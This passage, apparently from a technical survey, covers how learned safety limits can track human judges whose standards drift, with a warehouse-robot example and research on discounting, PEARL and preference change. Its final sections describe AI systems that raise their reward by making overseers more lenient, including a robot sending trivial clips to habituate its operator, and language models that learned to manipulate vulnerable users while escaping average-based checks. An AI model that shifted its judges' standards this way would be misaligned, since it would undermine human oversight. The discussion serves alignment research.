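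Suppose the warehouse operator still tolerates speeds up to 0.85 m/s but starts to reject any sharp turn near a person. One in ten passes includes such a turn, whatever the speed, and the risk score depends only on speed. If the engineer sets the limit at 0.85 m/s, the operator rejects 10% of the passes within it. Lowering the limit to 0.7 or 0.6 m/s leaves that rate unchanged, so no cut-off on this score can meet a 95% acceptance target.

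A conformal threshold could still catch 90% of the passes the operator would reject, because the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. But it would have to warn about every pass faster than roughly 0.69 m/s, including 47% of the straight passes the operator accepts. It would also still miss 37% of sharp turns, because the robot makes them slowly.

Feldman and colleagues found a similar effect when their flagged flights omitted one kind of accident. They built warning systems for a room with obstacles on both sides, allowing a 5% miss rate. When a quarter of the flagged flights came from one side and the rest from the other, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if the mix of later flights changed. But when all the flagged flights came from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other.

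An engineer can check whether a new cut-off is enough by measuring how often a rejected pass has a higher risk score than an accepted one. If only the tolerance has changed and the operator makes no slips, this is true for every such pair. In the sharp-turn example, it is true for 91% of pairs. Slips also lower the figure, so the engineer should compare it with the same operator's earlier results. The recordings must include sharp turns for the change to show up.

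Separate scores for different hazards let an engineer adjust one threshold at a time. If the robot already had a score for turning, the engineer could tighten that threshold without changing the speed limit. FlexGuard's categories could similarly allow a stricter threshold for sexual content than for misinformation, but Ding and colleagues tested only one threshold for all categories at each level. If no existing score measures the new hazard, the program has to relearn its score from labels that include the operator's new objection.

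## Updating the learned limit from recent judgements

When the program has to relearn its risk score, the engineer must decide what to do with the old labels, because only some of them still match the operator's standard. The program can phase out old labels at a chosen rate, or it can keep them all and estimate how the operator's standard has changed.

### Windows, discounting and restarts

A sliding window keeps only the most recent labels. In the warehouse, the last 200 labels were given while the operator's tolerance fell from 0.76 to 0.70 m/s. Acceptances and rejections in this window balance at 0.73 m/s, so that becomes the learned limit, instead of the 0.85 m/s learned from all 1,000 labels.

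Exponential discounting keeps every label but gives older ones less weight. The program multiplies the training penalty for each label by $\delta^k$, where $k$ is the number of labels given since and $\delta$ is slightly below 1. With $\delta=0.99$, a label counts half as much after 69 more judgements and less than 1% as much after 500. The most recent 69 labels carry half the total weight, so the learned limit is the tolerance from 69 judgements ago, which was 0.72 m/s.

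Discounted labels contain less information than the same number at full weight. If $w_i$ is the weight of label $i$, the effective number of labels is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is 199 for $\delta=0.99$. Discounting at this rate is therefore about as informative as a window of 200.

With a restart, the program keeps all labels at full weight until a monitor signals that the judge has changed, then discards the earlier ones. In the warehouse, the anchor-set monitor described earlier would raise an alarm after about 510 judgements. If the program discards those labels and no second alarm follows, labels 511 to 1,000 give a limit of 0.77 m/s.

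The comparison is different for a sudden change. Suppose the tolerance stays at 1.0 m/s for 1,000 judgements and then drops to 0.70 m/s at once, while the robot's speeds remain as varied as before:

| Labels used | Limit after the gradual fall | Judgements needed to adjust to the sudden drop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 m/s | 1,000 |
| Last 200 | 0.73 m/s | 100 |
| Discounted by 0.99 | 0.72 m/s | 69 |
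| Restart after an anchor alarm | 0.77 m/s | about 105 |

The restart is slow here because the monitor needs about 21 anchor verdicts to detect the change with confidence, and it gets only one for every five ordinary judgements. Restarting has the advantage while the operator's standard is steady, because a program that restarts only after an alarm keeps accumulating labels, whereas the window is limited to 200.

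Restarting also leaves the estimator with no labels when the alarm goes off. The engineer could estimate when the change began and keep the labels collected since then, or make the robot drive slowly until enough new labels arrive.

### Lag and sampling error

A shorter window reduces the lag but makes the limit depend more on chance. To see how much, take the operator who judges speed by eye, with errors of about 0.1 m/s, and suppose that passes are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. If the program fits a limit to the last $W$ labels, the lag is $0.00015\,W$ m/s and the typical sampling error is about $0.235/\sqrt{W}$. Together they give

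$$\text{error}^2\approx(0.00015\,W)^2+\frac{0.055}{W}.$$

| Window | Lag (m/s) | Sampling error (m/s) | Combined (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labels | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 100 labels | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 200 labels | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 labels | 0.150 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The best window is about 107 labels. If the tolerance fell eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and the combined error would double.

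For this operator, discounting by 0.99 has no advantage over the 200-label window. The difference between 0.72 and 0.73 m/s in the first table depends on verdicts that switch sharply at the tolerance. When the verdicts are blurred, the limit depends mainly on the average age of the labels, which is about 100 judgements for both methods.

These calculations need the drift rate, which an engineer usually doesn't know. The engineer can train several estimators with different discounts on all but the latest 50 verdicts, then choose the one that best predicts those 50. With so few verdicts, the choice will be noisy. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) proves that a seller who sets prices in a changing market can adapt to an unknown rate of change without fixing one restart schedule or memory length in advance. However, the seller sees a revenue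 figure after each price rather than a verdict.

### Old labels worth keeping

Discarding labels by age also removes some that are still correct. A hazard that occurs in one pass in 500 will be missing from a window of 200 labels about two-thirds of the time. If the robot has learned to drive slowly, recent labels may include no fast passes, and the estimator may lose the evidence that fast passes are unacceptable. Low and colleagues kept old labels to avoid this kind of forgetting.

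The direction of the drift shows which labels are out of date. When an operator becomes stricter about speed, only acceptances go out of date, because a pass that was too fast under the looser standard is still too fast. The engineer could therefore keep all rejections but discard any acceptance that is not among the last 200 labels. In the warehouse this again gives a limit of 0.73 m/s, and the program still has labels from higher speeds. If the operator becomes more lenient instead, the retained rejections keep the limit lower than necessary, which errs on the side of caution.

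However, mistaken rejections would then never expire. Suppose the operator wrongly rejects 2% of passes at a safe speed. After 5,000 judgements at that speed, the program would have kept all 100 mistaken rejections but only the 196 recent acceptances, giving an acceptance rate of 66%. The robot would have to avoid a speed that the operator accepts 98% of the time. Rejections therefore also need to expire, but more slowly than acceptances.

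### Discounting old preferences

The most developed version of discounting applied to human judgements comes from work on language models. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models directly on pairs of answers, into a version called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO).

Ordinary DPO assumes that each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed reward. NS-DPO lets the reward depend on the time $t$:

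$$P(a\text{ preferred to }a'\text{ at time }t)=\sigma\big(r(x,a,t)-r(x,a',t)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Son and colleagues do not try to reconstruct the reward at every past moment. They estimate only the current reward, at time $T$, and treat older preferences as weaker evidence about it. If $a_i$ is the preferred answer in pair $i$ and $t_i$ is the time of the judgement, training minimizes

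$$-\sum_i \delta^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T)-r(x_i,a_i',T)\big).$$

As in ordinary DPO, an answer has a high reward if the model being trained gives it a much higher probability than the original model did, so no separate reward model is needed. The only change from DPO is the weight $\delta^{T-t_i-1}$, and with $\delta=1$ the two methods are identical.

The same weights would work for accept/reject labels. In TraCeS, for example, the program could multiply each label's cross-entropy penalty by $\delta^k$ and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Low and colleagues did not test this.

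### The variation budget

Son and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best one for current preferences. They do not assume that preferences change smoothly or in one direction. They assume only a cap on the total change, called a variation budget:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert\le B.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the ideal model at time $t$, and the double bars denote the distance between two such lists. In the warehouse, the tolerance moves by 0.3 m/s in total. A tolerance that swung between 0.95 and 1.0 m/s six times would use the same budget, even if it ended where it began.

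For $n$ pairs and a model with $k$ features, the loss is at most of the order of

$$k\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},\qquad\text{with}\quad \delta=1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{kT}}.$$

Quadrupling the total change doubles the bound. If the total change stays the same, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many pairs, whereas standard methods for fixed preferences need only four times as many. The proof splits the error in the estimated parameters into a learning term, caused by noisy labels, and a tracking term, caused by the target moving. These correspond to the sampling error and the lag in the warehouse.

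If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to the length of the study. If labels also arrive at a steady rate, the bound grows as data accumulate, so collecting data for longer does not guarantee a better model.

The formula for $\delta$ is also hard to use. It requires $B$, which nobody knows in advance, and it omits constants. Its result depends on the units. With one feature, 1,000 judgements and a change of 0.3 m/s, the formula gives 0.983, but it gives 0.83 if the engineer measures the same change as 30 cm/s. The theorem covers only models whose scores are linear in fixed features.

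### Experiments with discounted preferences

Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with 20 pairs at each of 100 time steps. The preferences were steady for the first third of the steps, changed gradually over the next third and then were steady again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of current preferences correctly for any $\delta$ between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window did about as well when it covered the last 33 steps, the final steady period. Longer windows included conflicting preferences and did worse, while a window of 10 steps made training slower.

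They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three collections of preferences, and again measured the share of current preferences that the model ranked correctly. In the first collection, answers to survey questions shifted gradually from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored the dates. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made little difference.

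In the second collection, one automatic scorer supplied the early preferences and another the later ones. NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally when the scorers disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, but NS-DPO did better when the scorers disagreed on nearly all pairs, because it gives recent labels more weight. If the switch comes after 80 of the 100 time steps, only 20% of the labels come from the later scorer, but with $\delta=0.95$ they carry about 65% of the weight.

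The third test most closely resembles a change in a safety standard. Its 15,000 training pairs used prompts from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. Preferences favoured the more helpful answer before the switch and the safer one after it. NS-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO grew the more recent the switch was, because ordinary DPO had fewer examples of the safety preference to learn from. The largest gaps across the second and third collections were about 20%. When the preference shifted gradually, NS-DPO led by more than 10%.

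For the sudden switch from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues chose $\delta$ using the date of the switch:

$$\delta=1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_{\text{switch}}}.$$

A switch at step 81 gives $\delta=0.76$, so the older preferences have less than 1% of the total weight. An engineer who knew when the switch happened could delete them. The second collection is better evidence for using discounting when that time is unknown, because $\delta$ was 0.95 throughout.

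NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift. A discount of 0.95 over 100 time steps reduces the effective number of pairs to about 39%, so 10,000 pairs count as roughly 3,900, which is apparently still enough to train on. Discounting could hurt performance more in a program with only a few hundred labels from one operator.

Programs generated all the drift in these experiments, and the tests compare pairs of answers, which cannot show where a judge places a limit. The warehouse operator's change is mild by this standard, since it reverses the verdict on only 30% of passes between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. A test that averaged over all those passes might therefore show little benefit from discounting.

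### Forgetting only what has changed

Suppose the operator becomes stricter about speed but not about sharp turns. Discounting removes old evidence about both, so the program has to relearn a rule about turns that was still correct. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting old evidence only where predictions have been wrong.

Their program chooses one of four answers to show a user and sees the user's rating of that answer alone. A small neural network describes each combination of user and answer with 128 numbers, a vector $g$, and predicts the rating from them. The program also keeps a matrix $A^{-1}$ that records how uncertain it is about each direction in this 128-dimensional space. Its uncertainty about an answer is

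$$\sqrt{g^{\top}A^{-1}g}.$$

Each rating reduces the uncertainty for similar answers. In standard methods this reduction is permanent. In PEARL, if the prediction is further from the rating than is usual for that user, the program adds uncertainty back:

$$A^{-1}\leftarrow A^{-1}+\eta\,(\text{rating}-\text{prediction})^2\,gg^{\top}.$$

The term $gg^{\top}$ limits the change to the direction of the mistake, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A cap stops the uncertainty from rising above its starting level. The program then favours answers it is uncertain about, particularly for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

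Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After initial training, they reversed all the ratings of half the users. The average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| The same method without added uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the highest prediction | 0.601 |
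| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updating after the initial training | 0.541 |

Restarting scored about 2 points below PEARL on a 100-point scale, and discounting by 0.99 scored about 6 points below it. Milder discounting, by 0.999, matched the version without added uncertainty. When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always choosing the highest prediction scored 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance. When three-quarters of users' ratings were reversed, the program that never updated scored 0.480, which was worse than choosing at random.

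The comparison is not fully direct, because PEARL's predictions already come from a sliding window, with its network retrained on only the 2,000 most recent ratings. The selective forgetting affects which answers the program tries. The test also completely reversed each affected user's ratings, whereas the argument for PEARL is that a person usually changes in only some respects.

When learning a safety limit, the program should avoid actions it is unsure about. A robot that tried them would drive near people at speeds the operator might reject. The program could instead use the same uncertainty calculation to decide when the robot should slow down or which recordings to show the operator.

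Loosening the limit still requires some experimentation. *PREFER* (2026), a method for summarizing product reviews, followed a simulated reader whose interest moved gradually from one aspect of the product to another. Its estimates lagged behind these changes. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, probably because it kept sampling material the reader hadn't cared about before. In the warehouse, simulated replays could provide this variety without requiring a fast pass near anyone.

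### Changes in real people's answers

Most of this research simulates both the person and the change. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), for example, a language model simulates a user whose preference switches after 250 interactions from concise, casual answers to detailed, professional ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured changes in real people. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over two weeks. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session.

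On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, which independent mistakes alone would not explain.

Models trained on the participants' answers made 5% to 16% more errors for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people with stable answers and models. The unstable group's errors also grew over time, as they would if the labels had become stale, so discounting older answers might reduce them. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, and discounting could help with them. Others seemed to answer more or less randomly, and discounting their older answers would mostly discard useful data, so one discount rate for all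 judges would be a poor choice.

The variation budget treats every change in the target as real. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead assumes one fixed ideal and uses a budget to cap the total amount by which the people giving feedback depart from it. Under a variation budget, a program would follow the warehouse operator to 0.70 m/s. If the ideal were fixed at 1.0 m/s, a program that assumed a fixed ideal would treat the same verdicts as growing errors.

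### When rewards and constraints both change

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) studies constrained learning in which the reward, the safety measure and the behaviour of the environment can all change from one episode to the next. It sets a variation budget for each and assumes that the program is given these budgets, or at least upper limits on them.

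Their algorithm adjusts the policy and the weight on the constraint after every episode, much like the solvers described at the start. It also discards its estimates of how good each action is at fixed intervals and, on a separate schedule, resets the policy to choosing actions at random. In a simulator, these resets are a reasonable way to make the program explore a changed environment, but a real warehouse robot could not safely act at random.

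In the version for small environments where some policy always meets the constraint with room to spare, the average violation per episode after $M$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{B}{M}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $B$ now combines the budgets with the total change in the best policy. An eightfold reduction in the rate of change halves the bound, the same cube root that appeared in the warehouse calculation. If the constraint changes at a steady rate, $B/M$ does not shrink and neither does the bound.

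Ding and Lavaei add up the shortfalls and surpluses over all episodes, so a safe period can cancel out an unsafe one. They argue that this suits problems such as balancing energy supply with demand. It is much less suitable for a robot driving near people.

Their program is also given the safety measure as a number at every step, along with the required level. With a human judge, it would have to infer both from verdicts, while the measure and the level were changing. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It converts comparisons between two options into approximate slopes, which existing methods for tracking a moving objective can use.

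More recent work adapts safety constraints to changing surroundings. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a simulated car merges onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and the quality of the car's sensors vary. The program predicts changes in these conditions and adjusts the required gaps between cars in advance. It becomes more cautious if conditions may change faster than it can adapt, or if it has used up much of its allowance for unsafe driving.

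Under strong changes, the adaptive constraints reduced the average number of violations from 4.76 with fixed constraints to 1.55, but also reduced the reward from 119 to 110. A car with no constraints had 165 violations and a reward of 178. The underlying safety goals, such as avoiding collisions, stayed the same throughout. The program read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, and no person judged the driving, so the program would not increase the gaps if a passenger became more nervous in unchanged traffic.

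### Modelling the judge's caution

Instead of forgetting, a program can treat the judge's standard as one more quantity to estimate. Poletti and colleagues' model of stopping contains a suitable one. If $C$ is the total future cost the judge expects from the current situation, with later costs counting for less, then

$$P(\text{stop})=1-e^{-\alpha C}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ describes how cautious the judge is. When $C$ is 0.5, a judge with $\alpha=1$ stops the run 39% of the time, and a judge with $\alpha=2$ stops it 63% of the time.

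Poletti and colleagues compared the model with their 100 volunteers by keeping $\alpha$ at 1 and varying only how strongly the judge discounts later costs. Each volunteer watched nine videos. The researchers plotted results for four of these, and in three of the four, at least one discount setting produced a stop close to the volunteers' median time. Since the researchers could try several settings on each video, this shows that the model can produce realistic stopping times, but not that it predicts a particular person's.

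To follow drift, the program could let $\alpha$ change a little after each label and learn the cost function from all labels. A rise in stops would then raise $\alpha$, which changes the predictions for every situation. If $\alpha$ doubles, the probability of a stop rises from 10% to 18% where $C$ is 0.1, and from 86% to 98% where $C$ is 2. A program that discounts old labels would have to relearn each of these probabilities from new ones. The estimate of $\alpha$ would still lag behind the drift, because the program needs several labels to distinguish a change from chance.

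Modelling the trend can remove that lag. In the warehouse, the program could fit a tolerance that changes linearly with the number of judgements. This uses all 1,000 labels and gives the correct current limit of 0.70 m/s. For the operator who judges speed by eye, the typical error would be about 0.015 m/s, roughly half that of the best sliding window.

The assumption that the tolerance changes at a constant rate is a strong one, though. Suppose the tolerance falls from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s in the first 500 judgements and then stays there. A line fitted to all 1,000 labels ends at about 0.63 m/s, and the robot is slower than it needs to be. If the tolerance instead rises from 0.7 to 1.0 m/s and stops, the line ends at about 1.08 m/s, which the operator would reject. The program could avoid this second, more dangerous error by tightening the limit along a trend but never loosening it beyond what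 recent labels support.

### Other models of stops and interventions

A judge may also stop a run because of mistakes already made. *MAVRL*, by Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), models this with a hazard, the probability of a stop at a given step if none has happened yet:

$$h_\tau=1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\rho^{\,\tau-t}\Delta_t\Big).$$

$\Delta_t$ is how much worse the action at step $t$ was than the best available one, and $\rho$ makes earlier mistakes count less over time. A larger $\lambda$ means a less forgiving judge. If every action is 0.1 worse than the best available one and earlier mistakes keep their full weight, the chance that the judge lets the run continue past five steps is 47% with $\lambda=0.5$ and 22% with $\lambda=1$.

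Baur and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong level of forgiveness by simulating stops with one setting and training a program on them with another. They scored the policies from 0, for random behaviour, to 100, for a nearly optimal policy. With stops as the only feedback, the wrong setting reduced the score from 84 to 29 in one grid world and from 90 to 20 in another. When the program also had demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, the scores stayed at 100 and 90. The results varied a lot between the ten runs, but the drops with stops alone were large.

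The setting was wrong by a constant amount, so this did not test drift. A program that kept its original $\lambda$ while the judge became less forgiving would have a similar mismatch. Other kinds of feedback would help only if the judge still gave them in the same way as before.

Judges sometimes take over the controls instead of stopping the run. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a person who intervenes when their own action would be sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do:

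$$P(\text{intervene})=\Phi\big(Q_{\text{person}}-Q_{\text{expected}}-e\big).$$

The two $Q$ terms are the values of the person's action and of the robot's expected action, $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, and $e$ is the effort of intervening. The robot therefore also learns when the person does not intervene. In a study with 10 people and a robot arm that put a block through a matching hole, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions.

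In this model too, people can intervene less often for more than one reason. Suppose the person's action is worth 5, they expect the robot's to be worth 3, and $e$ is 1. They then intervene 84% of the time. If the robot improves and they expect its action to be worth 4.5, the rate falls to 31%. It would also fall to 31% if their expectations stayed the same and $e$ rose to 2.5 because they had become tired or more tolerant. Korkmaz and Bıyık set $e$ by hand for each task and assume that people know what the robot is likely to do.

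### Separating caution from cost

Stops alone cannot fully separate a judge's caution from the cost of what they see. In Poletti and colleagues' formula, caution $\alpha$ and cost $C$ appear only as a product, so doubling $\alpha$ and halving every cost changes none of the predictions. For example, a cost of 0.5 with $\alpha=2$ gives the same 63% stop rate as a cost of 1 with $\alpha=1$.

This does no harm at the start, since the engineer can set $\alpha$ to 1 and measure later changes against it. It becomes a problem when the stop rate rises, because a more cautious operator and a more slippery floor would have the same effect. If the program allows both $\alpha$ and the costs to change, the labels fit either explanation equally well.

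Even if the costs have stayed the same, the program needs labels for similar situations at different times. Suppose the robot drove at 0.9 to 1.0 m/s in the first month and at 0.7 to 0.8 m/s in the third. No speed appears in both months, so the third month's stops could fit either a more cautious operator or a higher cost for slow passes.

Anchor sets solve both problems, because the recordings and their costs do not change. If the operator stopped 39% of a set of recordings in March and stops 63% of the same set in June, $\alpha$ has doubled. The program can then use the ordinary labels to look for changes in the costs. This method assumes that the operator has become more cautious about everything in the same proportion. If they have become more cautious only about sharp turns, their verdicts on the anchor set will change unevenly, and a single $\alpha$ will not fit them.

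Apparently nobody has tested a time-varying caution parameter with real judges. Poletti and colleagues held theirs fixed, as did Korkmaz and Bıyık. Baur and colleagues mention that a program could infer $\lambda$ from the feedback, but they treat it as a constant and use only simulated feedback.

Estimating $\alpha$ also does not settle how the robot should behave. Poletti and colleagues' policy maximizes the reward minus the learned cost, and $\alpha$ does not appear in that objective. If the program attributed all the extra stops to a more cautious operator, the learned cost would stay the same and the robot would drive as before. To make the robot adapt to the operator's increased caution, the engineer would have to multiply the cost by the current $\alpha$, or require that the probability of a stop, calculated with the current $\alpha$, be low enough.

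## Deciding whether the learned limit should follow the judges

Suppose the anchor set shows that the warehouse operator's tolerance has changed, and recent labels put it at 0.7 m/s. The engineer can now make the robot follow the new tolerance, but the verdicts alone do not show whether it should, because that depends on why the operator's tolerance changed.

### Four kinds of change

An engineer who keeps anchor verdicts, a log of incidents and some measure of the operator's effort can often make a reasonable guess:

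| Change | Anchor verdicts | Outcomes | Effort | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter after learning of a hazard | Sudden shift, mostly on recordings that show the hazard | An accident, near miss or new measurement comes first | Same or higher | Tighten at once |
| Stricter because violations became rare | Gradual shift on borderline recordings | No new harm | Same | Tighten provisionally, then review |
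| More lenient after evidence of reliability | More borderline passes accepted, obvious violations still rejected | Long record with few incidents | Same | Loosen in small steps |
| More lenient through habituation | Obvious violations accepted too | No evidence of improvement | Less time per verdict, fewer comments | Keep the old limit |

The table is an inference from the studies described so far, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

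Suppose the operator learns that a fully loaded robot needs twice the distance to stop. They start to reject loaded passes at 0.85 m/s but still accept empty ones. The engineer should immediately tighten the limit for loaded passes, including on robots whose operators don't know this yet. Last week's acceptances of fast loaded passes were already mistakes, so the engineer can delete them all. Discounting them by age would be too slow.

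If the operator has become stricter only because fast passes are now rare, showing them recordings with the original mix of speeds may reverse the change. In the dot experiments, people called fewer in-between dots blue when blue dots became more common. If the operator still rejects 0.85 m/s after seeing the full range, the engineer has better grounds for adopting the new limit. Until then, the robot can keep to the stricter limit, though it will make fewer deliveries. The engineer should set a date for the review, or the limit may keep falling without anyone deciding that it should.

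Evidence of reliability applies only to the conditions that produced it. After 1,000 passes without a collision, an engineer can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 0.3%, if the passes are independent and conditions stay the same. But if all those passes were at 0.7 m/s or slower, they provide little evidence about the collision rate at 0.9 m/s. The engineer needs trials at the higher speed, for example with dummies in a closed aisle.

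The robot should not speed up when its operator has habituated and stopped paying attention. The operator's work should change instead, for example by showing fewer clips per hour or adding a second judge.

Real changes will often be harder to classify than this. In the kidney study, some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, which an AI system should ignore, or a preference settling with practice, which it should learn. The choices looked the same either way, and response time was not a simple guide, since people who took longer on average tended to answer the repeated comparisons less consistently. Keswani and colleagues conclude that programs need people's reasons as well as their choices. In the warehouse, the operator could give a one-line reason whenever they reverse an earlier verdict on an anchor.

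### Whose standard should count

People may disagree about which of a judge's standards should apply, even when they know why the judge changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

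One answer is that the latest judgement has authority over earlier ones. Alice has to live with the decision, and an assistant that kept to her earlier judgement would be overruling her in favour of her past self. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about whole societies, that a system which holds people to their historical preferences becomes increasingly misaligned as values change.

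Another reason to keep the original limit is that a standard set after careful thought has authority. Alice made her first request with this moment in mind. A company that writes down a speed limit after consulting its safety staff, its operators and the people who walk the floor has a similar reason to keep it when one operator becomes more lenient on a busy afternoon.

Both answers are harder to defend if the system has influenced the judge. In a second version of the story, the assistant learned in training that Alice is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet and approves of how the assistant behaved. Because the assistant helped shape her latest judgement, her approval is weak evidence that it served her well.

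### Why a system can gain from a lenient judge

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning so that the person's standard, written $\theta_t$, is part of the situation and can change in response to what the system does. If $R_\theta$ is the reward as someone with standard $\theta$ would score it, a system that learns from live ratings maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

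The person scores each step by $\theta_t$, the standard they hold at that moment. The system can therefore raise its total score by behaving better or by shifting the person's standard to one that is easier to satisfy.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. From the third step on, showing them earns a higher total score than doing nothing. They prove a general version for a person who has two possible standards and cannot change back after switching. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score after the switch than it ever could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, its best strategy is to cause the switch.

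Suppose a warehouse robot earns 7 points an hour when the operator tolerates 0.7 m/s and 10 when the operator tolerates 1.0 m/s. If it spends two hours sending the operator trivial clips, earning nothing, the operator starts to approve everything. Over $H$ hours in total, the robot then earns $10(H-2)$ points instead of $7H$, which is more whenever $H$ is at least 7. If the robot happens to try this during training and higher rewards follow, trial and error will reinforce the behaviour, even if the robot has no intention to manipulate anyone.

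The strength of this incentive depends on the training method. In TraCeS, the estimator stays fixed while the solver updates the policy, so the policy cannot increase its reward within a round by changing the judge. A system trained directly on users' approvals over long interactions can increase its reward by influencing those users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a check based on average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can find such strategies, but not how often they would work on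 real people.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, since the robot above gains nothing from a seven-hour plan if it looks only one hour ahead. But Carroll and colleagues note that some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

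Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose standard should score an action:

| Objective | Standard that scores each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's standard at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Their standard at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Their standard at the start | Can lock in an early mistake |
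| Natural shifts | The one they would hold without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve their standard |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, with influence forbidden | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic | The current one, for the next step only | Less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged | One standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | Often leaves only inaction |

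If the limit follows the judges' initial standard, the system gains nothing from later changes of mind, but it may gain from preventing them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him one. Retraining may not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same. An engineer who collects new labels from a habituated operator has the same problem.

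Carroll and colleagues' own cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every standard the person could come to hold. From the allowed policies, it picks one that cannot be improved under one standard without becoming worse under another. Suppose the warehouse operator's tolerance could end up anywhere between 0.7 and 1.0 m/s, and the operator would rather park the robot than let it exceed their tolerance. The robot may then drive at up to 0.7 m/s. If the operator could come to reject all movement near people, the robot has to stay parked.

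In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that a system following this criterion would often do nothing. They argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, as in teaching, so designers should govern it. Their system would maximize an estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One limit, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back at the end on the whole course of events.

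On its own, that limit has the same weakness as the final objective, because a habituated operator would look back and see nothing wrong. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, which would have to provide most of the protection here. Their proposal is an untested sketch, and the quantities it limits are hard to measure.

Their distinction between what the system does and how designers arrange the interaction is useful now, though. If an operator has become careless after reviewing 300 clips a day, the problem may be the schedule rather than the robot's policy, and the engineer can change the schedule without settling any question about authority.

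Carroll and colleagues also show why a formula alone cannot determine whether influence is desirable. They keep the mathematics of Bob's example but change the story, and in some versions the influence seems desirable. Accept and reject labels have the same limitation, since an acceptance looks the same whether it comes from justified trust or inattention.

### Writing the standard down

A company can avoid some of this by stating its limit in words. The written standard then changes only when somebody amends it, and each amendment can have a date, an author and a reason.

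Mu, Helyar and colleagues developed an early version of this approach at OpenAI, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They had found that human safety labels go out of date as guidelines change, and that annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own views. For example, when rating answers about self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries.

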